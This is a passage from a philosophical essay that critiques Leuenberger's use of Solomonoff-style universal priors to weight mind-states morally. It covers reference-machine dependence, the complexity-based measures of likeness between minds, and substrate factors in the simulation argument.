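If the constant is $c$ bits, one program can get longer by $c$ and the other shorter by $c$, so the difference between the two complexities can change by up to $2c$. With a 100-bit constant, a lead of 20 bits could become a lead of 220 or a deficit of 180. A hundred bits is also a low estimate, since it is about twelve characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter that runs one programming language in another is usually far longer.

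### Machines that make any policy look best

The choice of machine matters even more for an agent than for a predictor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the invariance theorem limits how much this choice affects prediction, but that no such theorem is possible for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) show why in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly.

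Their "indifference prior" is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ actions, each 0 or 1. The new machine reads $m$ extra random bits at the start of every program and flips the first action if the first bit is 1, the second if the second bit is 1, and so on. With $m = 1$, half the weight goes to programs that treat the action 0 as a 0 and half to programs that treat it as a 1. The action 1 produces the same mixture, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The same reasoning works for any $m$, so every policy becomes optimal. A program for the original machine needs only $m$ extra bits to run on the new one, which is 100 bits for a lifetime of 100 actions.

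The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of zero forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_{\text{hell}} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, hell has about 99% of the weight, so a deviation can be worth at most about 0.0099 even if it would earn the maximum reward under $\xi$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01 under the original mixture. Experience can't correct this, because the two environments give identical observations to an agent that never deviates. If AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do worse than random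 guessing, unless it looks only one step ahead and so ignores the threat.

The Legg-Hutter score is arbitrary in the same way. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Hibbard had already shown that a single environment can decide the score. On his machine, the one-bit program 1 computes the chosen environment, which gives that environment a weight of 0.5. Every other environment's program must begin with $n + 1$ zeros. With $n = 10$, all the others together weigh less than 0.001. An agent that earns the full reward in the chosen environment and nothing elsewhere scores at least 0.5, while one that earns nothing there and the full reward everywhere else scores less than 0.001. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*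 (Hibbard, 2011), he concludes that the measure can be unbiased only if the permitted machines are restricted.

Leuenberger's $V(a)$ is also an expected value under a universal mixture, so it is open to similar manipulation. A machine could give a short code to programs that put a miserable mind-state on the same tape as every state in which the agent is about to break some rule. An agent that always obeyed the rule would never find out that the threat was empty. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can make a reinforcement learner's average performance approach the best possible on any machine, though the learner must sometimes take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. Exploration can't help Leuenberger's agent in this way, because no action lets it observe how much weight another mind-state deserved.

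### Agreement in the long run

The usual reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Every universal prior dominates every other, so they agree on which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when two such priors are updated on the same growing sequence, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to zero, with probability one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this but notes that the convergence doesn't constrain predictions after any given amount of data.

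He illustrates this with a run of ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones", so the next bit is probably a 0. On a machine he calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, so the next bit is probably a 1. The name refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis. An eleventh zero would refute the program that switches after ten, but on some other machine the shorter program is one that switches after twenty or a million.

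Müller can use the convergence reply because his bit model concerns a record that grows without end. UDASSA assigns a probability to a single string, and Leuenberger weights one string given another. Neither theory has a growing sequence over which the probabilities from two machines could converge.

### Picking a machine, or averaging over them

Another reply is to exclude unnatural machines. Müller attempted this in 2010, before he developed algorithmic idealism. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a probability that depends on the length of the shortest program the first needs to simulate the second. The long-run fraction of time spent at each machine could have served as a neutral weighting, but he proved that no such stationary distribution exists. Hutter suggested accepting only machines that a reference machine can simulate with a short program,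 but Leike and Hutter point out that the choice of reference machine is still arbitrary.

Ebtekar and colleagues instead propose that everyone adopt one small machine by convention, as a "Schelling point", an option that people can coordinate on because it stands out. Each person's preferred programming languages and background knowledge go on the extra tape $q$, where the theory accounts for them explicitly. This is a reasonable way to keep the constants in theorems about prediction small. But if it were applied to Leuenberger's weights, a convention about computers would determine how much a stranger's suffering counts. Agreement on a convention gives nobody a moral reason to accept an answer that a different convention would have reversed.

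One can also assert only what holds on every machine, as McQueen and Müller do. Meulemans and colleagues' theorem about the mutual information between an agent and its surroundings is another example. Such claims are secure but rarely quantitative. The theorem doesn't give the amount of mutual information, so it doesn't determine whether an agent should cooperate in a particular prisoner's dilemma.

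The newest proposal is to average over machines and let the data select among them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* was designed for learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. It gives each machine $U_i$ a weight $\mathcal{H}(U_i)$, called a hyperprior, and predicts with

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x) = \sum_i \mathcal{H}(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x).$$

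Each new sequence shifts weight towards the machines that gave it a high probability. If a machine $U_\mu$ generated the whole collection, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of $U_\mu$ by at most $-\log \mathcal{H}(U_\mu)$. For a machine with a weight of $2^{-300}$, this bound is 300 bits, or 0.3 bits per sequence for a collection of a thousand. The bound per sequence tends to zero as the collection grows.

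The paper proves that averaging over machines in this way yields exactly the same class of priors as using single universal machines, so choosing a hyperprior amounts to choosing one more machine and does not give a neutral starting point. It also notes that the method is as incomputable as ordinary Solomonoff induction and depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on its machine. Learning from many independent examples could still correct a bad choice, but an agent in Leuenberger's theory has only its own mind-state to learn from, and with one example the bound is the full 300 bits.

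### Neth's dilemma

The two main objections to a universal prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Supporters answer the first by saying that the priors for different machines converge, and the second by saying that computers can approximate the prior. Neth shows that these two replies conflict.

An approximation that someone can use is a computable probability measure, so Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence that has probability zero under that approximation. Another approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two approximations then differ in which events have probability zero, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them.

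For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Putnam's construction, with ties again resolved by writing a 0, defeats it with an endless run of zeros. Suppose a second predictor starts with a probability of 1/2 that the sequence is all zeros and 1/2 that it comes from a fair coin. If only zeros appear, the second soon assigns a probability close to 1 to the zeros continuing forever, while the first still assigns this a probability of 0. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that, more generally, if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives a positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

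If we permitted only approximations that agree about what is impossible, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, and the point of Solomonoff's theory was to rule out none. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the universal prior has little content, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some universal machine and some limit on running time.

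Neth considers the reply that the incomputable prior represents one's real beliefs and the approximations are only tools for calculation. He doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. This doubt doesn't apply to UDASSA or algorithmic idealism, in which the prior is a fact about observers or a law that governs them. But it is a problem for Leuenberger, who hopes that future researchers will find efficient approximations. Two research groups could both follow his programme, approximate the prior in different ways, and never come to agree.

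### What one mind-state can correct

Leuenberger uses only one piece of evidence, the agent's present mind-state $a$, because it contains everything the agent now knows. A brain state of perhaps $10^{16}$ bits includes a lifetime of memories. If the laws of physics shorten its description by a billion bits, a 100-bit constant is far too small to offset that.

But the weights depend on what else is on the tape. Suppose that two programs both write $a$ in the same position and differ only in the other mind-states they write. The agent's evidence fits both equally well, so the reference machine still sets their odds. Tomorrow the agent will be in a new state $a'$, and the calculation will start again from the same prior with $a'$ in place of $a$. The agent may learn a great deal about a stranger by then, but no observation can show that the stranger should have counted $2^{-45}$ as much as the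 agent instead of $2^{-35}$. Experience therefore can't improve the weights that Leuenberger's mixture gives to other mind-states, which matter most for his ethics.

The table applies a 100-bit constant to some comparisons from earlier sections, using the same rough or invented figures.

| Comparison | Difference in bits | Possible difference on another machine | Does the order survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
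| 1,024 copies of one mind-state and a single copy of another | 10 | −190 to 210 | Not necessarily |
| One's own later state and a stranger's | 35 | −165 to 235 | Not necessarily |
| Bob's 1,000-bit record and a million-bit program for Alice's world | 999,000 | 998,800 to 999,200 | Yes |
| A replica on Mars and a rocket passenger in the same state | 0 | 0 | Yes, they stay equal |

Differences of more than 200 bits keep their direction when the machine changes. Copies alone could guarantee this only if there were more than $2^{200}$ of them, or about $10^{60}$. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, argues that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be "orders of magnitude less conscious" than the brain. A difference of three orders of magnitude is only about ten bits, so a different machine could remove or reverse it.

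The comparison between the replica and the rocket passenger still holds, for another reason. They are the same string, so any given machine assigns them equal weight. Leuenberger's verdict on perfect teleportation therefore does not depend on the choice of machine.

Strangers' weights are also limited on every machine, because the discounts on the tape add up to at most one, and so the weights of all mind-states do too. Eight billion strangers in different mind-states therefore can't have an average weight above one in eight billion. But this limit doesn't determine the weight of an agent's own later states, so it leaves the ratio $\Lambda_Z$ between strangers' weights and the weight of those states undetermined.

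## Whether conditional complexity measures likeness between minds

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, it would remain unclear whether the weights measure similarity between mind-states, as Leuenberger thinks they do. He concludes that the more similar two mind-states are, the more weight they give each other, and he puts the weight $w(b\mid a)$ at roughly $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$. But $K(b\mid a)$ counts only the bits that one must add to $a$ to get $b$. That number can be small because $b$ has a lot in common with $a$, or because $b$ contains very little information.

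### A near copy and a short stranger

Let $a$ and $b$ be patternless strings of 1,000 bits that share their first 900 bits, and let $c$ be a patternless string of 50 bits unrelated to $a$. Given $a$, a program for $b$ has to supply only the last 100 bits, so $K(b\mid a)$ is about 100. A program for $c$ has to supply all 50 bits, so $K(c\mid a)$ is about 50. The unrelated string therefore gets $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times the weight of the near copy. The normalised information distance reverses the order, with $b$ at 0.1 from $a$ and $c$ at about 1, the maximum.

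The chain rule explains the result. Since $K(b\mid a^*)$ equals $K(b)$ minus the mutual information $I(a:b)$, the weight is, up to a constant factor,

$$w(b\mid a) = 2^{-K(b)}\cdot 2^{\,I(a:b)}.$$

A string's weight doubles with every bit it shares with $a$ and halves with every bit of its own complexity. The weight of $b$ is halved 1,000 times and doubled 900 times, while the weight of $c$ is halved only 50 times and never doubled, so $c$ ends up with more weight. Leuenberger's conclusion therefore holds among states of equal complexity but can fail when complexities differ. *Normalized Information Distance* gives the example of the *Mona Lisa*. A short instruction turns the painting into a blank canvas, but turning a blank canvas into the painting takes a full description of it. By conditional complexity, the blank canvas is closer to the *Mona Lisa* than a copy with a slightly different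 smile is.

The weights in the two directions can also be extremely unequal. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{w(b\mid a)}{w(a\mid b)} = \frac{m(b)}{m(a)} \approx 2^{K(a)-K(b)},$$

in which the shared information has cancelled out. However much two minds have in common, the simpler one receives more weight than it gives, and by a factor that depends only on their complexities. The string $c$ receives $2^{-50}$ from $a$ and gives back $2^{-1{,}000}$.

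Human memory is asymmetric in the same direction. Chater and Vitányi (2003) point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that people mistake complex things for simple ones more often than the reverse. For example, people remember a wobbly street plan as a grid of right angles, and mauve as bright red. Chater and Vitányi attribute this to details fading from memory and assume that psychological distance itself is symmetric.

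### Multiplying the two weights

To relate his weights to similarity, Leuenberger multiplies the weights for the two directions. The product is $2^{-200}$ for $b$ and $2^{-1{,}050}$ for $c$, which puts the strings in the right order.

Psychology has a precedent for multiplying the weights in the two directions. In identification experiments, people or animals learn a different response to each of a few stimuli, and experimenters record how often the stimulus for one item prompts the response for another. Roger Shepard found that these confusions become exponentially rarer as the psychological distance between items grows. His measure multiplies the probabilities of confusion in both directions, divides by the probabilities of correct responses and takes the square root. Chater and Vitányi prove that, if the probabilities are computable, the measure is proportional to $2^{-(K(a\mid b)+K(b\mid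 a))/2}$ for almost all pairs of items, which is the square root of the product of Leuenberger's two weights.

However, the product does not always match likeness. The table adds a state $d$ of 10,000 patternless bits, the first 1,000 of which are an exact copy of $a$.

| State | Bits shared with $a$ | Weight from $a$ | Product of the two weights | Normalised distance from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
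| $b$ (1,000 bits) | 900 | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-200}$ | 0.1 |
| $c$ (50 bits) | 0 | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-1{,}050}$ | 1 |
| $d$ (10,000 bits) | 1,000 | $2^{-9{,}000}$ | $2^{-9{,}000}$ | 0.9 |

The product puts $d$ far below $c$, although $d$ contains all of $a$ and $c$ contains none of it.

If the product is used, the weights also no longer follow from maximising the expected utility $V(a)$. An agent in state $a$ needs the probability of finding $b$ on the tape given that it has found $a$, which $w(b\mid a)$ expresses. The additional factor $w(a\mid b)$ concerns an agent in state $b$, so it has no place in $V(a)$. Justifying the product therefore requires a separate moral premise that likeness matters.

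In an earlier example, one's own later state took 30 bits to specify and a stranger's took 65, and eight billion strangers together counted nearly a quarter as much as oneself. If the bit counts are the same in both directions, the product also doubles the gap from 35 bits to 70, and all the strangers together count only about $7\times10^{-12}$ as much as oneself.

Taking the square root, as Shepard did, brings the gap back to 35 bits but makes the total weight infinite. There are $2^n$ states that consist of $a$ followed by $n$ more bits, and each would have a weight of about $2^{-n/2}$, so their combined weight would be about $2^{n/2}$, which grows without limit. Using the smaller of the two weights leaves the gap at 35 bits, and the Kraft inequality keeps the total finite. But it also puts $d$ below $c$, and it doesn't follow from $V(a)$ either.

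### Lifeless strings and insects

A state contributes its weight times its utility to $V(a)$, so the weight of $c$ doesn't affect $V(a)$ if $c$ feels nothing. Leuenberger makes this reply about "dead" strings in general, whose utilities he expects to be insignificantly small. In the example, the utility of $c$ would have to be less than $10^{-15}$ of the utility of $b$ to be insignificant. He doesn't claim that the utilities of dead strings are exactly zero. He compares his prior to panexperientialism, the view that every physical thing has some experience, and adds that a future superintelligence might take such strings into account.

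An essay on the website Reducing Suffering finds a similar problem in deciding which computation a physical system is carrying out. It considers weighting each interpretation by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the program that translates physical states into computational ones. This greatly favours trivial computations. For example, any process implements a machine that passes from one state to another if we call everything before some moment the first state and everything after it the second. According to the essay, either such computations have so little value that their weight doesn't matter, or they dominate ethics because they occur everywhere in physics and minds like ours are rare.

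Insects are harder to dismiss than strings that look dead, because they may well be able to suffer. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing a bee's mind-state takes 1,000 bits given yours, and describing a stranger's takes 1,100. The bee's state then gets $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight of the stranger's. A bee has roughly a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. If utility were proportional to the number of neurons, the bee's would be 86,000 times smaller than the stranger's, which offsets only about 16 of the 100 bits. The reply about negligible utility therefore doesn't cover simple minds.

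Leuenberger's better defence is that $V(a)$ adds up all states. Given only your own state, the stranger could be in about $2^{100}$ times as many states as the bee. Each has only $2^{-100}$ times the weight of a bee's state, but together they weigh about the same, and an action that helps the stranger in all of them counts with their combined weight. He also notes that agents can ignore what they cannot influence. Most of the weight of a 50-bit string comes from programs that simply print it, and these contribute the same amount whatever the agent does. The preference for simple minds is therefore a serious problem for comparisons between single states, but a much smaller one for decisions that maximise $V(a)$.

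For real minds, though, likeness may hardly affect the weights. Leuenberger assumes that physics is deterministic and that the shortest program for a person's state computes the universe and then finds the person in it. The rough figures used for UDASSA were 160,000 bits for the laws, 1,000 for a program that reads minds and 330 for a place and time. Given the program for your state, specifying another human mind in the same universe takes at most 330 more bits, and specifying a bee's takes perhaps another 1,000 on top of that. A stranger is then at a normalised distance of about 0.002 from you and the bee at about 0.008, both far closer than $b$ is to $a$. A stranger who shares your temperament and convictions is no closer to you than one who shares neither, unless they happen to be easier to locate.

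If physics involves chance, a program for another brain must also specify the chance events that left traces in that brain but not in yours. Siblings then count as closer by this measure than strangers, because they share some of the chance events that shaped their genes, and old friends count as closer than new ones. This kind of likeness is a shared history, and two people with the same history can feel very differently.

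### The same mind in more or less detail

The string for a mind-state could describe every molecule in the brain or only the activity of its networks. Leuenberger argues that the choice hardly affects the ratio of two weights. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ now be molecular descriptions of three minds, and $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ coarser descriptions of the same minds. He claims that if $c$ counts ten times as much as $b$ for an agent in state $a$, then $c'$ counts about ten times as much as $b'$ for an agent in state $a'$.

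The argument needs four assumptions:

1. Even the coarse descriptions are rich enough that the shortest program for each one computes the universe and finds the mind in it.
2. All three minds run on the same kind of hardware, so a single program can turn each detailed description into the coarse one.
3. The cost of converting a pair of descriptions is the sum of the costs of converting each one, apart from a constant that is the same for both pairs.
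4. The coarse states are distinct enough that almost all the weight of the pair $a',b'$ comes from programs that compute the detailed pair $a,b$, and similarly for $a',c'$.

The weight of each coarse pair is then the weight of the detailed pair multiplied by a common factor, which cancels in the ratio.

The descriptions must be rich, which limits how coarse they can be. If the world program is 160,000 bits long, a description shorter than 20 kilobytes takes fewer bits to print directly than to generate with that program, and a list of someone's current sensations and moods could easily be that short.

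The requirement of distinct states fails when many detailed states have the same coarse description. Suppose a million bees are in slightly different molecular states of equal weight but share one coarse description, while each person still has their own. The coarse bee state has the summed weight of a million detailed states, so the ratio of its weight to that of a person's state rises by a factor of a million. This is most likely to happen with simple minds. The bees' total weight stays the same, so $V(a)$ doesn't change as long as the omitted details don't affect how the bees feel.

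A change of code is less drastic, because it keeps all the information. Müller's set of universal priors stays the same under any reversible recoding of the kind described earlier. *Law without law* proves this by attaching the recoding to the output of a universal machine and showing that the combination is also universal. McQueen and Müller conclude that the meaning of a state lies in its computability relations to other states and not in its particular bits. They compare the bits to the coordinates of an event in general relativity, which physicists can choose freely without changing any prediction.

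Leuenberger's weights have this property only approximately. If a program of $r$ bits can translate between two codes in both directions, switching codes changes each conditional complexity by at most about $r$ bits, so the ratio between two weights changes by a factor of at most about $2^{2r}$. Müller avoids this problem by claiming only what holds for every universal prior. Leuenberger wants definite ratios, so he would have to fix the code as well as the machine.

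### Wiring, function and feeling

Measured by program length, two states are also nearly identical if a short program turns each into the other. A photograph and its negative are very close by this measure, which seems right because they look alike. Chater and Vitányi accept that two items with opposite values on every feature are close, since a short program can reverse them all. If a mind-state recorded each feeling as a number from very bad to very good, the states of a person in bliss and a person in agony could be a few bits apart.

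Program length therefore can't measure how alike two minds are in what they feel. $K(b\mid a)$ can still serve as a weight, because the utility $u(b)$ accounts for the difference in feeling. A sufferer who otherwise resembles you gets a high weight and a negative utility, so relieving their pain is worth a great deal.

Two minds can also feel alike but have very different strings. Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) discusses evidence that each brain develops its own neural code. One person's code would look random to another person's brain. If two listeners enjoy the same piece of music in the same way, but each brain has a billion bits of arbitrary wiring of its own, their states are about a billion bits apart.

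The normalised information distance isn't guaranteed to reflect a shared trait such as loving music or suffering. The 2012 paper *Information Distance* says the distance reflects the dominant feature that two objects share, but that guarantee covers only features that place few strings near any given one. A distance that put all music lovers, or all sufferers, at zero from each other would place far too many strings near each one.

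Some choice of features is unavoidable. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) discusses the information distance alongside Satosi Watanabe's Ugly Duckling theorem, which shows why. If every possible grouping of two swans and a duckling counts as a property, any two of the animals share exactly two properties: membership in the group of just those two and in the group of all three. The swans are then no more like each other than either is like the duckling, unless some properties matter more than others. The information distance favours properties that short programs can exploit, but there is no reason these should be the ones that matter to the minds that have them.

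Özkural wants physical details to count, so he proposes to measure the likeness between a brain and a simulation of it on a digital computer by the mutual algorithmic information between their complete physical descriptions. These descriptions differ in material structure (tissue versus chips), in architecture, and in the simulation program, which has no counterpart in the brain. He concludes that the simulation probably has experiences, but with a different "texture", much as a film keeps its content when transferred from 35 mm stock to a digital file. The simulation would still report that nothing had changed, because its memories would also replay in the new texture.

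In the table, mutual information correctly ranks $b$ above $c$. But it ranks $d$ above both, because it doesn't count anything in a state besides the shared part. By this measure, an archive holding a description of your brain among a million others would be as much like you as an exact replica.

Özkural's inference from bits to experience relies on physicalism. If mental states are physical states, he argues, a significant physical change must bring some mental change. Yet a complete physical description includes parts that don't contribute to thought, such as mitochondria, and he sees no good reason why we should experience their workings. He also allows that if experience is in the brain's electromagnetic field, a prosthesis that accurately copied the signals of neurons could in principle reproduce it perfectly.

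Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. The question is whether the machine has the same internal causal and computational structure as the brain, meaning that their parts can be matched one-to-one in a way that preserves the relations between them. If it does, and if consciousness depends on this structure, the extra bits needed to describe the chips and software make no difference to experience.

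The Reducing Suffering essay describes functionalism as a sliding scale of how much of the structure has to match. At the finest grain, a system has to reproduce the interactions of individual molecules, so only a biological brain would do. At the coarsest, only outward behaviour counts, so a giant lookup table with the right answers would qualify. The essay favours a loose match of general abilities such as memory, planning and avoidance of harm, and treats the choice of level as a decision about what to care about.

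Leuenberger's argument about levels of detail was meant to make this decision unnecessary, but it doesn't apply to a brain and its simulation, because they run on different hardware and his assumptions exclude that. If their functional descriptions are identical, the simulation gets the highest possible weight at the functional level, but at the physical level it may be billions of bits away from the brain.

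Likeness also fails to match concern when you love someone who is algorithmically remote from you. Leuenberger replies that their fate affects your own future happiness, but this works only if you have a future. A parent who will die tonight may still be able to buy life insurance for the benefit of such a child. On Leuenberger's theory, the child's later states have almost no weight, and the parent has no later states for the child's fate to affect, so the policy is valuable only for the peace of mind it gives the parent this evening.

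## Whether the cost of locating and decoding a mind should count

Two minds that think and feel exactly alike can get very different weights if one runs on a brain and the other on a computer. If locating the mind and decoding its state takes 20 more bits for the computer than for the brain, the computer's mind-state gets about a millionth of the weight of the brain's.

### Reading a mind out of a physical history

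Leuenberger writes $\varphi$ for a record of every physical event in the history of the universe. Up to a constant factor, a mind-state $a$ in that universe then has the weight $M(\varphi)\cdot m(a\mid\varphi)$. The first factor is the same for every mind in the universe. The second is the probability that a random program outputs $a$ when given $\varphi$. The program has to both locate and decode the mind, and it may perform any computation on $\varphi$ to do so.

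The substrate factor of a group $Z$ of mind-states on one kind of hardware is the average of this second factor:

$$s(Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{a\in Z} m(a\mid\varphi).$$

Some penalty for decoding seems unavoidable, because without one any crystal could count as containing a mind. The Reducing Suffering essay makes the same point with five gas molecules, which "run" a small Turing machine if one lists what each molecule's position means at each step. The essay also cites Paul Almond, who proposed measuring how strongly an object implements an algorithm by the programs that can detect the algorithm in it. If a short detection program exists, he expects that many others do too.

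This argument does not show that each bit of decoding should halve a mind's weight. The list of meanings needed to decode a human mind from a wall is about as long as the mind-state, perhaps $10^{16}$ bits, while a decoder for a simulated brain might be a million bits long. One could exclude the wall by counting a mind fully whenever its decoder is much shorter than its mind-state, and this rule would treat the brain and the computer alike.

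In 2012 Carl Shulman, who has written about the moral status of digital minds, compared read-out code to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls psychophysical laws, which connect physical states with experiences. Suppose a robot uses Solomonoff induction to predict the images from its camera. As in Hutter's two-part theories, the program needs both a simulation of physics and read-out code for the camera, and the simulation runs the same way with or without that code. The read-out code then determines whether the robot should expect to keep seeing after someone rebuilds the camera from different but equivalent parts.

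If the read-out code is a law of nature, a longer code makes the law less probable. Suppose a law covering only brains is 20 bits shorter than one that also covers computers, and these are the only candidates. Simulated minds then have about one chance in a million of being conscious, but if they are conscious, they are as conscious as we are. The law that also covers computers might instead be the shorter one. Chalmers holds that experience depends only on a system's fine-grained functional organisation, and a law of that kind need not mention neurons or chips.

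### Head counts in the simulation argument

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations will run detailed simulations of their ancestors. He concluded that at least one of three propositions is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can do this, almost none of those that survive choose to do it, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He reasoned that if simulated human lives far outnumber biological ones, any given human is probably simulated.

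Leuenberger objects that this counts every mind equally. He multiplies each head count by the substrate factor, so the odds of being in the set $S$ of simulated human mind-states rather than the set $R$ of biological ones are

$$\frac{|S|}{|R|}\cdot\frac{s(S)}{s(R)}.$$

Suppose that there are $2^{30}$ simulated minds, about a billion, for each biological one.

| Extra bits to decode a simulated mind | Ratio of substrate factors | Odds of being simulated |
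|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2^{30}$ to 1 in favour |
| 20 | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{10}$ to 1 in favour |
| 50 | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{20}$ to 1 against |

In the last row, all three of Bostrom's propositions can be false at once. Many civilisations could survive and run enormous numbers of simulations, and we would still have only about one chance in a million of living in one. Leuenberger therefore calls the argument a false trilemma.

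Leuenberger also rejects a much more extreme figure from Özkural, who put the probability that we are simulated at $2^{-99{,}000}$ because whoever built the simulation would be so complex. Leuenberger treats the simulators and their machine as part of $\varphi$. The laws that generate brains also generate the simulators, so no program has to describe them separately.

The revised formula fails if the substrate factor changes as the number of minds grows, which depends on how the program locates a mind. If it uses coordinates in space and time, each additional mind takes about the same number of bits to find, and the table is correct. But the program could search the history for minds on one kind of hardware and then pick one by its position in the list. With $2^{30}$ times as many minds, specifying the position takes about 30 more bits, which cancels the advantage of having more minds. The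 odds in the three rows would then be 1 to 1, $2^{20}$ to 1 against, and $2^{50}$ to 1 against.

Leuenberger's 2021 essay describes a locator of this second kind. It uses parts of the decoder to recognise minds and then selects one. The number of bits needed to select one grows with the logarithm of the number of minds. By the rough bit counts used for UDASSA, such a search can also take fewer bits than coordinates. If so, the number of simulations barely affects the odds, and the formula should not contain head counts.

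### The two doors

The 2021 essay applies the same idea to a single choice. In Leuenberger's thought experiment, a scientist scans your brain and runs a simulation of you in a simulated copy of your room. You talk to your double by video, and neither of you can tell who is the original. The room has a red door and a blue door. The original gets a large sum of money for leaving through the red door and nothing for leaving through the blue door. The simulated person dies painlessly after leaving through the blue door but is tortured to death after leaving through the red door, and the money is not worth the torture.

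You should take the blue door if the odds that you are the original are 51 to 49, but the red door is the better gamble at a million to one, unless the torture is more than a million times as bad as the money is good. Leuenberger estimates these odds by dividing the shortest program for your present experience into four components.

| Component | Task | Difference between brain and computer |
|---|---|---|
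| 1 | Compute the history of the universe | None, or almost none |
| 2 | Find your mind in it | Small |
| 3 | Translate physical events into a description of the mind's computations | Large |
| 4 | Derive the structure of the experience from that description | Negligible |

Once a program has recognised the motion of electric charges in a brain, it is close to describing what the neurons are doing. In a computer, the same kind of motion represents binary numbers, and several layers of software separate those numbers from the shapes and voltages of simulated cells. Leuenberger notes that even a 20-bit difference would make you a million times more likely to be the original. He recommends the red door because software is usually far more complex than 20 bits.

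The complexity of the software is a poor guide to the length of the decoder. The software sits in the computer's memory, so it is already part of $\varphi$, and the decoder only has to specify how to interpret it, which may take few bits. The Reducing Suffering essay considers a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. This looks like 1 + 1 = 2, but the numbers are 8, 8 and 4 if one reads the digits from right to left, and 14, 14 and 13 if one swaps zeros and ones. A decoder can specify the reading direction and whether to swap the digits with about one bit each.

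Brains have arbitrary codes as well. According to one hypothesis, bursts of dopamine signal that a reward was better than expected, and bursts of serotonin signal that it was worse. Evolution could just as easily have reversed them. Nobody has estimated the total difference between brains and computers, and even its sign is uncertain. Leuenberger himself thinks a quantum computer or neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits resemble neurons, could in principle have an advantage over the brain.

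### From less probable to less conscious

Leuenberger then concludes that a realistic digital emulation is orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies. He supports this with an analogy. If a thousand people are at place A and ten are at place B, and you don't know where you are, you are a hundred times more likely to be at A, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. He infers that probability scales with the quantity of consciousness.

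In this example, the two quantities match because both depend on the number of people. In the room with two doors, each kind of hardware runs one person, and the probabilities differ because the two programs differ in length. That gives no independent reason to think the amounts of consciousness differ.

If extra bits for decoding a mind reduced its consciousness, extra bits for locating it would have to reduce it too. Carlsmith imagines identical people in numbered rooms. In binary, 1,000,000 has 19 more digits than 1, so the person in room 1,000,000 could have about a 500,000th of the weight of the person in room 1. Carlsmith finds it absurd to give one person a lollipop instead of saving another person's arm because the first has a shorter room number. To avoid this result, Leuenberger would have to explain why decoding affects how conscious someone is when locating does not.

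He also considers interpreting the number as the probability that a mind is conscious at all. He rejects this because someone could then believe they were conscious and be completely wrong. However, he accepts that people with an extremely low substrate factor would in practice be philosophical zombies, beings that act like conscious people but have no experience. These people too would believe they were conscious and be almost completely wrong.

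The advice to take the red door depends on this same step. The simulated person reasons as the original does, gets the same odds and also takes the red door. One of them therefore gets money, and the other is certain to be tortured to death. As in Dai's example of the scientist with the die, the probability of being a particular copy doesn't determine which policy is best. Leuenberger needs to show that the copy's suffering hardly matters, because otherwise someone who evaluates the policy as a whole will reject it.

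His earlier theory does not show it either. In that theory, a brain and a computer that realise the same string share a single weight, and the hardware affects only how much each realisation contributes to that weight.

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the opposite position in 2014. Their principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in substrate. Leuenberger suggests replacing "same conscious experience" with "same quantity of conscious experience". This makes the principle compatible with his view but removes most of the protection it offered, because a being's substrate may determine how much conscious experience it has.

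Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that if you cannot tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you are, both deserve equal moral weight. This principle rules out the amendment, because the original and the copy in Leuenberger's rooms are designed to meet that condition. The essay's author admits trouble with some of the principle's implications, but the principle at least explains why the copy's torture should matter to the original.

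### Duplicated brains, thick wires and slow machines

Leuenberger's conclusion also assumes that the amount of an experience can change while the experience itself feels the same. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that it can. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. And in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, nobody could cause any additional pain.

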